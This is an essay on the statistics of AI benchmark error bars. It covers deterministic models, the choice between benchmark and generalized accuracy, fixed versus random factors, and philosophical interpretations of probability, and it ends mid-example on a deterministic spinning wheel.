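# What AI benchmark error bars measure: sampling variance and unmodelled deterministic factors

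## What a benchmark score is and what its error bar claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what an AI model can do, and companies publish the scores when they release a model. The score is usually the percentage of questions the model got right. Some publishers add an error bar, a range around the score such as "80%, give or take 3.5 points", which readers take as a guide to how far they can trust the score.

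In statistics, an error bar usually describes how much a result would vary if someone repeated the study. For example, a pollster who phones another thousand voters gets a different percentage. But a benchmark's questions stay the same, and a model may give the same answers every time. People who publish evaluation results interpret error bars differently in that case.

### Items, answers and runs

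An item is one question or task in a benchmark. Some items are multiple-choice questions, and others are tasks, such as fixing a software bug, that a model works on over many steps using tools. In the simplest scoring, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and the benchmark score is the average. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. Of these papers, 81.3% used exact matching against a correct answer to score at least some answers, and 17.1% used another language model as a judge.

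A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At higher temperatures, less probable tokens come up more often. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same question gets the same answer on every run (one pass through all the items).

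Scores can vary widely between runs of the same model on the same benchmark. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of a single configuration on LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks that test how models use software tools. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. Some of this variation came from the grading, because on every run a language model writes new key points for each task and judges the answer against them. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of professional work in business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another, although the testers had reset the software to the same state before each run.

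Setting the temperature to 0 does not eliminate this variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench Verified. At temperature 0, one agent's score still ranged from 18.2% to 21.4%, and another's from 19.8% to 25.2%. They attribute the variation to how the models are run, specifically to rounding in the arithmetic, the splitting of work across processors and the way a server batches requests. A deterministic model, one that repeats its answers exactly, is therefore something of an idealisation. It is useful here because it removes one source of variation completely, which lets us ask what variation remains.

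### From a score to an interval

Suppose a model answers 400 of a benchmark's 500 items correctly, for a score of 80%. Suppose too that the model and the marking are both deterministic, so a rerun gives the same result on every item.

The usual error bar calculation starts with the variance of the item scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean. Each of the 400 correct items is 0.2 above the mean of 0.8, a squared distance of 0.04, and each of the 100 wrong items is 0.8 below it, a squared distance of 0.64. The average over all 500 items is 0.16. For right-or-wrong scores, the variance always equals the share right times the share wrong, which here is 0.8 × 0.2.

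Up to this point the arithmetic only describes 500 results. The next step brings in an assumption. If the item scores are independent random draws, the variance of their average is the variance of a single draw divided by the number of draws. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 percentage points. This is the standard error: the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) that the score would have over repetitions of the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this formula for right-or-wrong items and builds the 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The 1.96 comes from the bell-shaped normal curve, which averages of many independent draws roughly follow and which has 95% of its area within that distance of the centre. In the example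 the interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that this method gives bars that are much too narrow on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items, but 500 is enough to set that trouble aside.

The "95%" in a 95% confidence interval describes the procedure that produces the interval. If someone repeated the whole exercise many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the target quantity, the number the analyst is trying to estimate. Statisticians call this share the coverage. Any one calculated interval either contains the target or doesn't, so strictly speaking, 95% is not the probability that the target lies between 76.5% and 83.5%. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, puts this point in a footnote and calls it pedantic,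 since the two readings usually lead to the same numbers with large datasets. That is reasonable for most purposes, but the point is harder to dismiss for a deterministic model. Coverage is defined by repetitions, and the most obvious one, rerunning the model on the same questions, gives the same score every time.

### What could have varied?

Running the benchmark again gives the same score, 80%. The standard deviation of the scores over a thousand runs would be zero, but the formula gave 1.8 points, so that figure cannot be measuring variation between repeated runs.

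The mismatch also occurs, to a lesser degree, with agents that behave randomly. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent averaged 63.5% over its ten runs on the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Miller's formula gives a standard error about twice as large, 2.2 points, for a single run with that score.

Short explanations of confidence intervals tend to leave this out. In the lay summary of their paper, Bowyer and colleagues start from the fact that models do not always give the same answer to the same question, and then ask the reader to imagine running the benchmark many times. By that explanation, the interval for the deterministic model should have zero width.

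*LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), a paper on models that screen abstracts for systematic reviews (literature surveys that follow a fixed protocol), draws this conclusion openly. It argues in a footnote that once a model has classified every abstract for a given review, the whole population has been measured, so the standard error of any performance measure is zero and a confidence interval is invalid. It allows intervals when a study tests only a subsample of the abstracts or pools results from several reviews. By the same reasoning, the model in the example scored exactly 80% on those 500 items, and that score has no uncertainty for an error bar to show.

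In February 2025 Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, published a query from the economist Ilan Strauss and the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, who asked why evaluations of language models so rarely report uncertainty. They observed that language models seem to be deterministic as computations, since the same input under the same conditions should give the same probabilities for the next token, and most of the variety in the output comes from the random choice that follows. But they held that uncertainty should persist even without that random choice, because nobody can test every possible combination of input and output. Their claim is about untested inputs, so it can hold even if the model always gives the same answer to the same question.

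Gelman replied that he knew too little about the evaluation of language models to explain the omission, but he offered general advice, which Strauss reprinted the next month in *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025). He suggested repeating the computation from different starting points, because the spread of the results gives an approximate lower bound on the uncertainty that comes from randomness inside the computation. He noted that this fails for linear least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, which produces the same line from any starting point. To go further, the analyst needs a model, explicit or implicit, of how the data were collected. Rerunning the 400-of-500 example also gives no information about uncertainty, so any estimate of it depends entirely on what the analyst is willing to assume about the 500 items.

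Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, replied in the comments that OpenAI does measure error bars internally. He blamed their absence from publications on "bad historical convention and laziness" and on the needs of a worldwide audience. He added that even "sample size" can be ambiguous, and gave the example of GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with, say, 3 topics, 150 questions, 10 sampled answers per question and 1 trained model. For a score of 80%, the simple formula gives a standard error of 1.0 point if we count the 1,500 answers and 3.3 points if we count the 150 questions. If we count trained models, the sample size is one, which is too small to calculate a standard error. Counting answers is wrong for a deterministic model, because the ten answers to each question are identical and shrink the error bar by a factor of about three without adding information. For other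 models, the right count depends on what the error bar is for.

The puzzle has two broad answers. One is that the items could have been different. Miller treats the questions as a random draw from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population of questions. On another draw, the same model with the same fixed habits would have been given other questions and might have got 391 or 412 right. The 1.8 points describe that variation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this variation data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which is variation between a model's answers to the same question. The example has no prediction noise. Testing a model on one fixed set of questions cannot measure data noise directly.

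The other answer is that the analyst is uncertain about something fixed. When a tossed coin has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled, but a person who hasn't looked still has good reason to call the odds even, because the probability describes what that person knows. The model's accuracy on untried questions may also be fixed, in which case the interval describes how precisely 500 results estimate it. Under either answer, the interval's meaning depends heavily on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers the items in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the broader universe of similar questions.

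### How often benchmark papers report uncertainty

Intervals are rare, as Strauss and O'Reilly said. Of the 445 papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, about 71 (16.0%) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The reviewers started with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, screening by GPT-4o mini left 522, and 29 experts read those and kept 445.

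The figure is somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the categorical questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. But even after a generous correction, most benchmark papers would still lack any statistical treatment of their scores.

Bean and colleagues describe the items in any benchmark as in effect a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Miller asks his readers to suppose that this sample was drawn at random. Yet only 17.1% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used random sampling to choose any of their items, and 7.0% used it exclusively.

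An earlier survey, *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024), examined 2,054 works that cite the GPT-3 paper or the GPT-4 technical report. Among those that claimed state-of-the-art results, 25% included statistical tests, and that share fell by five points between 2023 and the first half of 2024. The two surveys cover different papers and use different criteria, so the difference between this 25% and the later survey's 16% is not evidence of a decline.

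Nobody seems to have repeated the 445-paper count for work from 2025 or 2026, and the signs since then are mixed. In March 2025 Strauss wrote that system cards, the documents companies publish about their models, still generally lacked intervals. By mid-2026 Arawjo was seeing more error bars from AI developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Almost all of these showed one standard error either side, which gives only about 68% coverage, and most were not clearly labelled. The only report he had seen with 95% intervals was from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. This is one specialist's impression rather than a survey, but other sources agree with it. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* (2026), a review of current methods, calls their adoption uneven, and Bjarnason and colleagues note that most papers on agents still report a single run per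 task.

Published results often omit basic settings too. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the model, benchmark and metric combinations lacked at least one field needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature. They did not count missing error bars, but a reader who does not know the temperature cannot judge whether a rerun was likely to give the same answers.

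Where an error bar does appear, its label matters as much as its width. A conference checklist, reprinted in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), calls for authors to state which factors of variability their error bars capture, and whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error. Arawjo quotes a label from Anthropic that gives some of this information: "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems". Bootstrapping means recalculating a score on random redraws from the data. If the redraws are among repeated answers to each problem, as the wording suggests, the model that scored 400 out of 500 would get a bar of zero width, whereas Miller's formula gives it a bar of 3.5 points either side.

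## Choosing what the interval is about

If a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly, an error bar of zero width and one of 3.5 points either side can both be correct. The zero-width bar describes the model's accuracy on those 500 items, while the wider bar describes its accuracy on a much larger collection of which the 500 are supposedly a sample. The results are the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot use them to decide which bar is appropriate and has to choose the target quantity before calculating anything. Leaving the choice until later also lets someone who wants a difference between two models to look significant pick the target with the narrowest interval.

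### Five possible targets

The same 80% can estimate at least five quantities. The table lists them from narrowest to broadest and gives the standard error each implies for the deterministic model. The harness is the software that presents items to a model, gives it tools and limits, and collects its answers.

| Target quantity | What stays the same | What could have been different | Standard error in the example |
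|---|---|---|---|
| Score in this run | Everything | Nothing | 0 |
| Benchmark accuracy | Model, items, prompt, harness | The model's answers | 0, because the answers repeat |
| Generalized accuracy | Model, prompt, harness | Answers and items | 1.8 points |
| Accuracy across set-ups | Model | Answers, items, prompts, harnesses | Unknown from one set-up |
| Performance in real use | Model, at most | All of these, plus the users, their tasks and what they count as success | Unknown from the benchmark |

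The score in this run is a record of what happened, like the result of a football match. It can be wrong if the software miscounted, but it has no sampling error.

Benchmark accuracy is the model's accuracy on the fixed items, averaged over the answers it could have given. An item that the model would solve on 70% of runs contributes 0.7. The distinction matters only for models whose answers vary, and for them it can matter a lot. For one of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, a single run estimates benchmark accuracy with a standard error of 1.1 points and generalized accuracy with a standard error of about 2.2 points.

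An average over possible answers may also be the wrong quantity to estimate. *Prompting Science Report 1* (2025) tested models 100 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond and used standards stricter than average accuracy. One standard counts a question only if the model is right on all 100 attempts, and another allows up to 10 failures. A model that answered every question correctly on exactly 80 of its 100 attempts would have an average accuracy of 80% but score zero on both standards.

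Generalized accuracy is accuracy on a population of questions like those in the benchmark, so the analyst has to specify which questions count as similar. NIST estimated the difficulty of each GPQA Diamond question and found the chemistry questions particularly hard for the models it tested. A population with a larger share of chemistry questions would therefore give a lower accuracy. Two analysts could both set out to estimate generalized accuracy but estimate different quantities because they assume different populations.

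The two broadest targets need data that an ordinary benchmark run doesn't provide. Estimating how much scores vary between prompts takes more than one prompt, just as estimating variation between items takes more than one item. Real use also differs from a benchmark in other ways. For example, people may phrase requests badly or accept an answer that a marking script would reject.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

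The terms benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy come from *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues that NIST published in February 2026 as AI 800-3. The report compares ways of estimating the two, using data from 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond.

On GPQA Diamond, the choice of method barely changed the estimated accuracies, but it did change the intervals. The simplest method, already applied to the 500-item example, gave much wider intervals for benchmark accuracy than a valid method did, because the standard deviation across questions includes the differences between easy and hard questions. Those differences add uncertainty if other questions could have come up, but a fixed set always contains the same easy and hard questions.

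For generalized accuracy, the simple method gave valid intervals. Running each question several times made them narrower, and a statistical model of question difficulty narrowed them further but required extra assumptions. They were still wider than the valid intervals for benchmark accuracy because they include the uncertainty from selecting the questions.

As a result, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. This sounds contradictory, but it is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose two deterministic models take the 500-item test. Model A gets 400 right and Model B gets 390. They disagree on 110 items: A alone is right on 60 of these, and B alone is right on 50. On this benchmark A is better by exactly 2 points, and no rerun will change that. On a fresh set of 500 items, the models would disagree about different items,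 and those might well favour B. A split of 60 to 50 would be unremarkable in 110 coin tosses. The standard error of the difference, if the items are a random sample, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{110/500 - 0.02^2}{500}} \approx 0.021,$$

so the 95% interval for A's advantage runs from about −2.1 to +6.1 points. A is certainly better on these items, and it may or may not be better on items like them.

The same pattern appears when a model's answers vary and each question is run repeatedly. More runs per question narrow the interval for benchmark accuracy towards zero width, so any real difference on the fixed set eventually becomes significant. The interval for generalized accuracy stops shrinking once only the variation between questions remains, and after that only new questions can narrow it.

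Keller and colleagues leave the choice of target to the evaluator, according to NIST's summary of the report. The summary adds that evaluators often treat benchmark questions as representative of a larger set, which makes generalized accuracy a reasonable target. That seems right, but it depends heavily on whether the questions are representative. Whether an analyst may assume a superpopulation that nobody sampled from is a separate problem.

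### When the items are much of the population

Sometimes the population is real but not very large, which falls between a fixed set and an infinite population. Suppose a benchmark's creators wrote 1,000 items and released 500 of them, chosen at random, and the target is the model's accuracy on all 1,000. The model's results on the released items are known, so only its results on the 500 unreleased items are uncertain.

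The correction for this multiplies the usual standard error by the square root of the share of the population that remains untested:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{500}{1000}} \approx 0.013.$$

The standard error falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 points. Statisticians call the second factor the finite-population correction. We can get the same answer without the formula. If both halves are random samples from the same source, their scores typically differ by about 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points. The full score is the average of the two halves, so the known half's score typically differs from it by half as much, again about 1.3 points.

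With a population of 10,000 items, the standard error is 1.7 points, barely below the original figure. Beyond that, the population's size hardly matters, so the usual formula can treat it as infinite. If the 500 items are the whole population, the untested share is zero, and so is a deterministic model's standard error. If a model's answers vary between runs, the correction removes the error from choosing the items but not the error from that variation.

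*LLM4SCREENLIT* argues against giving an interval once a model has classified every abstract for a literature review. This argument holds if the target is the model's performance on that review, but fails if a reader wants to know how the model would do on the next review.

### When a fixed set is the right target

A list of important open problems in mathematics is an example of a fixed set. If a system solves 3 of 10, people care about those three solutions. Few would care how it might do on a hypothetical population of equally famous problems, which would be hard to define. A published test can also be the right target when a decision refers to it by name. If a contract requires 80% on a named benchmark, the question is whether the model reached 80% on it.

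More often, people read a score as evidence of how a model will perform on questions outside the benchmark. A hospital choosing a model to answer clinical questions will ask it different questions from the benchmark's, and a developer who claims better scientific reasoning is claiming more than a higher score on 198 multiple-choice items.

Statisticians faced the same choice long before language models existed. W. Edwards Deming's *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) separated enumerative studies from analytic ones. An enumerative study informs a decision about the material being studied. For example, a buyer assays samples from a shipload of ore to decide what that shipload is worth. Similarly, the US uses census counts to allocate seats in Congress, and for that purpose it matters only how many people live in an area, not why. An analytic study informs a decision about the process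 that produced the material, with the aim of improving future results. Trials of drugs and wheat varieties are analytic because people run them to choose treatments for future patients and varieties for future crops.

Deming distinguished enumerative from analytic questions by asking whether a complete count would settle them. It settles an enumerative question, apart from any faults in the method of measurement, but leaves an analytic question open. Decades earlier, Deming and Stephan (1941) had made much the same point about the census in *On the interpretation of censuses as samples*. They accepted that a census must be complete if its purpose is to count the population on a given date. But as a basis for scientific generalisation or for action, they wrote, it "is only a sample", because the data come from the past and the inferences are about the future.

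The same test applies to benchmarks. Suppose a model has answered every item and will always give the same answers. If those answers settle the question, the target is accuracy on the benchmark, and no interval is needed. If someone still wants to know which model to deploy, the question is analytic.

Deming was much less optimistic about analytic questions than the phrase "generalized accuracy" might suggest. He argued that an investigator can reduce the sampling error to any chosen level in an enumerative study, but that nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic one, because the exact conditions of an experiment never recur and no statistical method extends a result to patients, soils or voltages outside the range tested. He quoted an airline's letter promising that nine aircraft would complete 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service,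 and asked how past tests could cover every future condition. Afterwards, he required the experts he worked with to state in advance the range of stress they would test and to explain that the results would hold only within it.

By this standard, an interval for generalized accuracy is incomplete, because it allows for other items but assumes the same prompt, harness and type of question. Deming thought that knowledge of the subject had to be used to judge the remaining uncertainty. He also suggested comparing two treatments first under widely different conditions, such as contrasting climates, instead of typical ones. For language models, that would mean comparing them under a few very different prompts and harnesses before paying for thousands of extra items.

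### Fixed and random factors

Anything that varies in a study, such as people, items or prompts, is a factor. An analysis treats a factor as fixed when its conclusions cover only the cases tested, and as random when it treats those cases as a sample from a larger group. The choice depends on the claim, so the same 500 items are fixed for someone reporting a score on a named test and random for someone estimating ability on similar questions.

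Psychologists have argued about this for fifty years. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read nouns faster than verbs and tests 50 people on 20 nouns and 20 verbs. The usual analysis once averaged over the words and treated only the people as a sample. A significant result meant that another 50 people would probably also read these 20 nouns faster than these 20 verbs. But the nouns on the list may just have been shorter, so a claim about nouns in general has to allow for other words as well as other people. Herbert Clark's *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) named the error of making the general claim without allowing for other words.

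The error can be large. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments to measure how often different tests would report an effect that did not exist. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation between people or between items, but not both, could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate, turning a nominal 5% into 50% or more. Tests that allowed for both were too conservative when there was little variation of one kind.

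Clark's criticism changed how psychologists analyse language experiments, but *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* (Raaijmakers et al., 1999) found that misconceptions about it remained common. According to *Studying Individual Differences in Language Comprehension*, treating items as random is now well established in the psychology of language. Other fields were slower to adopt it. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* reanalysed brain-imaging studies, treating the pictures or words as a sample, and found much smaller standardised effects than the usual analysis gives, probably because the studies used few stimuli. Many researchers accept sets of only five stimuli, though most would distrust a comparison between two groups of five people.

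In *The generalizability crisis*, Tal Yarkoni (2022) extended the complaint from words to everything a psychologist might hope to generalise over, including tasks and research sites. He argued that a verbal claim and a statistical test should refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that in psychology they usually do not. Researchers routinely treat people as a random factor but rarely treat the other factors that way, which can greatly inflate false positives. One of his examples is a study in which words about cleanliness changed moral judgements. A cautious reader could conclude only that 40 particular words had this effect on Plymouth undergraduates who rated six particular dilemmas. Further experiments that varied the words, the dilemmas and the people could support a broader claim.

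The journal published 38 commentaries on the article. Some commentators asked whether psychology's problems came more from its constructs (the abstract qualities its tests are meant to measure) than from generalisation. If a test of "moral disgust" does not measure moral disgust, sampling more dilemmas will not fix it. Others suggested crowdsourced studies as a remedy, with many teams testing one idea using different materials.

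Another difficulty with Yarkoni's programme is that nobody can list all possible tasks or stimuli, so it is unclear what a random sample of them would be. The same is true of prompts and harnesses. But this seems a better reason to narrow the claim than to ignore the variation. Benchmark reports could meet his minimum demand, that the words and the statistics refer to the same thing, with little extra work.

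Miller's formula treats the items as random, which the psychologists did not, so it avoids the error Clark identified for items. An error bar from "bootstrap sampling within problems", such as the one Arawjo quoted from Anthropic, appears to treat the problems as fixed. That is correct for accuracy on the benchmark itself, but anyone who uses the bar to judge the model's ability on other problems makes the error Clark described. Both kinds of bar usually treat the prompt and the harness as fixed.

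### How the choice changes a ranking

Results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, show how much an interval depends on which factor is treated as random. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) used existing results from 15 models that had answered the questions under 100 prompt wordings. They took 100 questions from each subject and calculated an interval for each model's rank. To do this, they tested every pair of models and counted how many models were significantly better than a given one and how many were significantly worse. If three of the other 14 are significantly better and ten are significantly worse, the model's interval is fourth to fifth.

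They repeated the analysis, changing the units whose variation determines the standard error. The average difference between any two models was the same each time.

| Unit | Number of units | What the result extends to | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each question under each prompt | 570,000 | Only this set of results | Models clearly separated |
| Subject | 57 | New subjects with their questions | Intervals overlap; three models could be fourth |
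| Prompt wording | 100 | New wordings, same questions | Models clearly separated |

With subjects as the unit, much of the models' apparent ranking became uncertain, because models that did well in one subject often did less well in another. Prompt wording made little difference to the ranking. Having more prompts than subjects does not fully explain this, since the result held when Neuhof and Benjamini used only 57 randomly chosen wordings. The data date from 2024 or earlier, so the relative effects of subject and wording may differ for newer models.

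Neuhof and Benjamini say that the analysis with 570,000 units supports conclusions only about the specific evaluation set, but it is hard to find any target, including that one, for which the analysis is right. If the questions, prompts and recorded answers are all fixed, the order of the models on them is known and no test is necessary. If any of them could have been different, results from the same question or subject are not independent, and treating them as independent will usually give intervals that are too narrow.

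They also checked whether the differences were large enough to matter by ignoring any smaller than 2 points. The rank intervals then overlapped whichever unit they used. In 27 of the 57 subjects, including virology, little or nothing separated the models, so someone choosing a model for virology would learn almost nothing from the overall MMLU ranking.

That person needs yet another target, the model's rank in one particular subject. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) set aside 10 MMLU subjects and used the other 47 to construct intervals for a model's rank in the unseen ones. The intervals contained that rank at least 45% of the time on average, which was the level the method was designed to reach. That is far below 95%, and the unseen subjects came from the same test, with the same style of question.

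Besides prompt wording, a set-up includes the interface through which a system is tested. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) compared seven systems' scores through an API, the connection that software developers use, with their scores in the chat interface that ordinary users see. All seven scored lower in the chat interface, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The reported standard errors for these gaps were only about half a point, so chance is a poor explanation.

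The gaps were uneven enough to change the order of some systems. Through the API, the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.7%. In the chat interfaces, Gemini scored 86.1% and Claude 87.3%. An employer who wants a chatbot for its staff needs the chat-interface scores, and no interval calculated from the API results alone would have predicted them.

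## Whether a confidence interval needs chance in the world

Choosing a target quantity settles what an interval is about, but it leaves open where the interval's probabilities come from. A sceptic could accept all five targets and still object that nothing about a deterministic model is random. The objection runs as follows:

1. A confidence interval describes the results of a chance process.
2. A deterministic model that answers a fixed list of items involves no chance process.
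3. Therefore, a confidence interval for that model's score describes nothing.

The argument works only if "chance process" means the same thing in both premises. If it means a process whose outcome the laws of physics do not determine, then premise 2 is true, but premise 1 implies that far more than benchmark intervals are meaningless. A poll's interval would be meaningless if the pollster picked phone numbers with ordinary software, because that procedure is deterministic. If all of physics turned out to be deterministic, the intervals from every drug trial would be meaningless too.

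Suppose instead that a chance process is anything that produces stable frequencies in an irregular order. Premise 1 is then much easier to accept, but premise 2 no longer follows from the fact that the model repeats its answers.

The choice between these meanings depends on what a probability is. Philosophers have given several answers, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that we might think of them as analyses of different concepts of probability. Three of these answers are relevant to the sceptic's argument.

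### Physical chance

In the 1950s the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a probability is a propensity, a tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce certain results. A loaded die tends to land on six because of the weight inside it and the way people throw it, and it has that tendency even if someone throws it only once. This view suits models that sample their answers. If a model, prompt and harness together have a 70% tendency to solve an item, a single run shows one result of that tendency.

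A deterministic model solves each item either always or never, so its tendency to solve any given item is either 1 or 0. Someone who thinks of probability as a tendency has to accept both premises, and the sceptic is right unless chance enters somewhere else. It could enter if the benchmark's creators chose the items with a physically random device, but most don't use random selection of any kind.

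Popper's writings also contain a less strict version. *Karl Popper's propensity interpretation of probability* finds two accounts in them of what a propensity produces, either the outcome of a single experiment or certain relative frequencies in the long run. The long-run version is compatible with determinism. Spinning this wheel by hand could tend to give red half the time even if the exact speed of each spin determines its colour, and premise 2 would then be open to doubt.

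Both versions face the objection that nobody can say what kind of tendency a propensity is without mentioning probabilities, so propensities cannot explain what probabilities are. Benchmarks add a practical difficulty, because an analyst can say that the process of writing questions has an 80% tendency to produce ones the model can solve, but this does not show that such a stable process exists.

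### Long-run frequency

Richard von Mises (1941), in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, defined probability using a kollektiv, an endless sequence of results that meets two conditions. First, the share of each result must approach a limit, which is its probability. Second, the order must be so irregular that a gambler cannot change that limit by choosing which results to bet on using only their position and the earlier results. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... meets the first condition, with a limit of one half for each result, but fails the second because a gambler who bets on 1 after every 0 always wins. Von Mises answered the objection that real sequences are finite by pointing out that geometry assumes infinite straight lines even though real ones are finite.

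By this definition, a single event has no probability of its own. Yap (2022) quotes von Mises's maxim that the collective comes first, then the probability. Von Mises refused to discuss the probability that Napoleon was a historical person, because the question does not belong to a sequence of repeated observations.

A frequentist can therefore reject premise 2. Chance is a property of the sequence of results, and the model's internal workings do not settle whether the sequence has it. If customers send a model an endless, irregular stream of questions, a deterministic model could get 80% of them right in an order no gambler could exploit. This is the best case for applying the frequency view to benchmark scores, because "80% on questions like these" sounds like a claim about a frequency.

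Most benchmarks are a fixed set of items, say 500, and not part of a longer sequence. The analyst has to imagine the rest of the sequence, although von Mises meant his theory to describe observable mass phenomena. The order of the items can also break his second condition. If a benchmark lists its hardest subject last, a gambler who knows the order can profit by betting against the model near the end.

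Von Mises would have conceded more to the sceptic than other frequentists do. In *Probability, Statistics and Truth* he denied that a statistical theory of large-scale events is compatible with a deterministic theory of the small-scale events beneath them. But he was also suspicious of measurements that never vary. If people measure a table with a tape marked only in whole centimetres, they get the same length every time only because the unit is coarse. Marking answers right or wrong is coarse too, since a model's token probabilities can shift slightly between runs without changing a single mark. Still, the 1.8-point standard error is about how the model does on other questions, and measuring the same 500 answers more finely would not reveal that.

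### Degree of belief

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti held that a probability expresses how strongly a person believes something. *On the Probability Concept* (de Finetti, 1933) starts from the conjectures that everyone makes and acts on in daily life. According to Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti’s Thought*, de Finetti rejected both determinism and indeterminism. His view therefore doesn't require us to ask whether a model's answers are really random. He would reject premise 1, because on this view an interval describes a person's uncertainty about the model's accuracy, and people can be uncertain about something that is already settled.

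This can make an interval sound like mere opinion. De Finetti's reply relied on exchangeability. Galavotti's *The notion of subjective probability* credits this idea with filling the gap between frequency and degree of belief. A person treats results as exchangeable if they think the order carries no information. For example, an analyst who has no reason to think any item is easier than another should consider every arrangement of 400 right and 100 wrong answers equally probable.

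De Finetti proved that this judgement has a surprisingly strong consequence. If someone regards an endless sequence of right and wrong results as exchangeable, their probability for any particular series of $n$ results with $s$ right must have the form

$$P = \int_0^1 \theta^{s}(1-\theta)^{n-s}\,dF(\theta).$$

Here θ is the long-run share of right answers, and $F$ describes the analyst's beliefs about that share. The formula is the same as for a coin with unknown bias θ, whose tosses are independent given θ. The analyst needs to judge only that order doesn't matter, not that the model contains such a coin. The independent draws that the standard error formula assumes follow mathematically from that judgement.

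Suppose the analyst starts out considering every accuracy from 0% to 100% equally plausible. After 400 right answers out of 500, the rules of probability give beliefs centred on 79.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points and 95% of the belief between about 76.3% and 83.3%. Miller's formula gave 76.5% to 83.5%. The influence of the starting opinion fades as observations accumulate, as von Mises also noted, so a different one would usually change little if it were spread smoothly over the possible values.

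Statisticians call the new range a credible interval. Given the analyst's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the accuracy lies inside it, which is what many readers wrongly take a confidence interval to mean. So de Finetti's approach keeps roughly the same numbers but replaces the confidence interval with a credible interval.

Learning a little about the items can also make exchangeability an unreasonable assumption. An analyst who learns that 100 of the 500 items are about chemistry, and that the model is weak at chemistry, can no longer treat all 500 as exchangeable. It might still be reasonable to treat the chemistry items as exchangeable with one another, and the other 400 as exchangeable with one another, but that leads to a different calculation.

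The theorem also requires an infinite sequence. Suppose someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one black ball and one white. The two possible orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable, but the second ball is certain to differ from the first. No coin of unknown bias can guarantee that two tosses will differ. To use the theorem for a benchmark, the analyst has to treat the 500 items as the start of a much longer series that is exchangeable throughout. The theorem does not determine which new questions would belong to that series, and two analysts can disagree about it.

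### How a deterministic wheel produces stable frequencies

Premise 2 depends on the assumption that a deterministic process cannot involve chance. Henri Poincaré and later Eberhard Hopf developed the method of arbitrary functions, which shows how such a process can still produce stable frequencies. Strevens's *Probability Out Of Determinism* explains Hopf's version with a spinning wheel painted in equal red and black sections. The numbers in the following example are invented.

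Suppose the wheel has 20 sections, alternately red and black, and a fixed pointer. Friction slows it steadily, so that a push of $v$ turns per second always carries it through

$$N = 5v^2$$

turns before it stops. A push of 2 turns per second gives exactly 20 turns. Say that this leaves the pointer at the start of a red section. A push of 2.0025 gives 20.05 turns, which is one section further, and the pointer reaches black. Another 0.0025 brings it to the next red section. Anyone who knew the exact speed could name the colour in advance.

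The possible speeds therefore fall into narrow bands that lead alternately to red and black. As the speed rises from 1.5 to 2.5 turns per second, the wheel's total movement rises from 11.25 turns to 31.25. The extra 20 turns cover 400 sections, so this range of speeds contains 200 red bands and 200 black ones.

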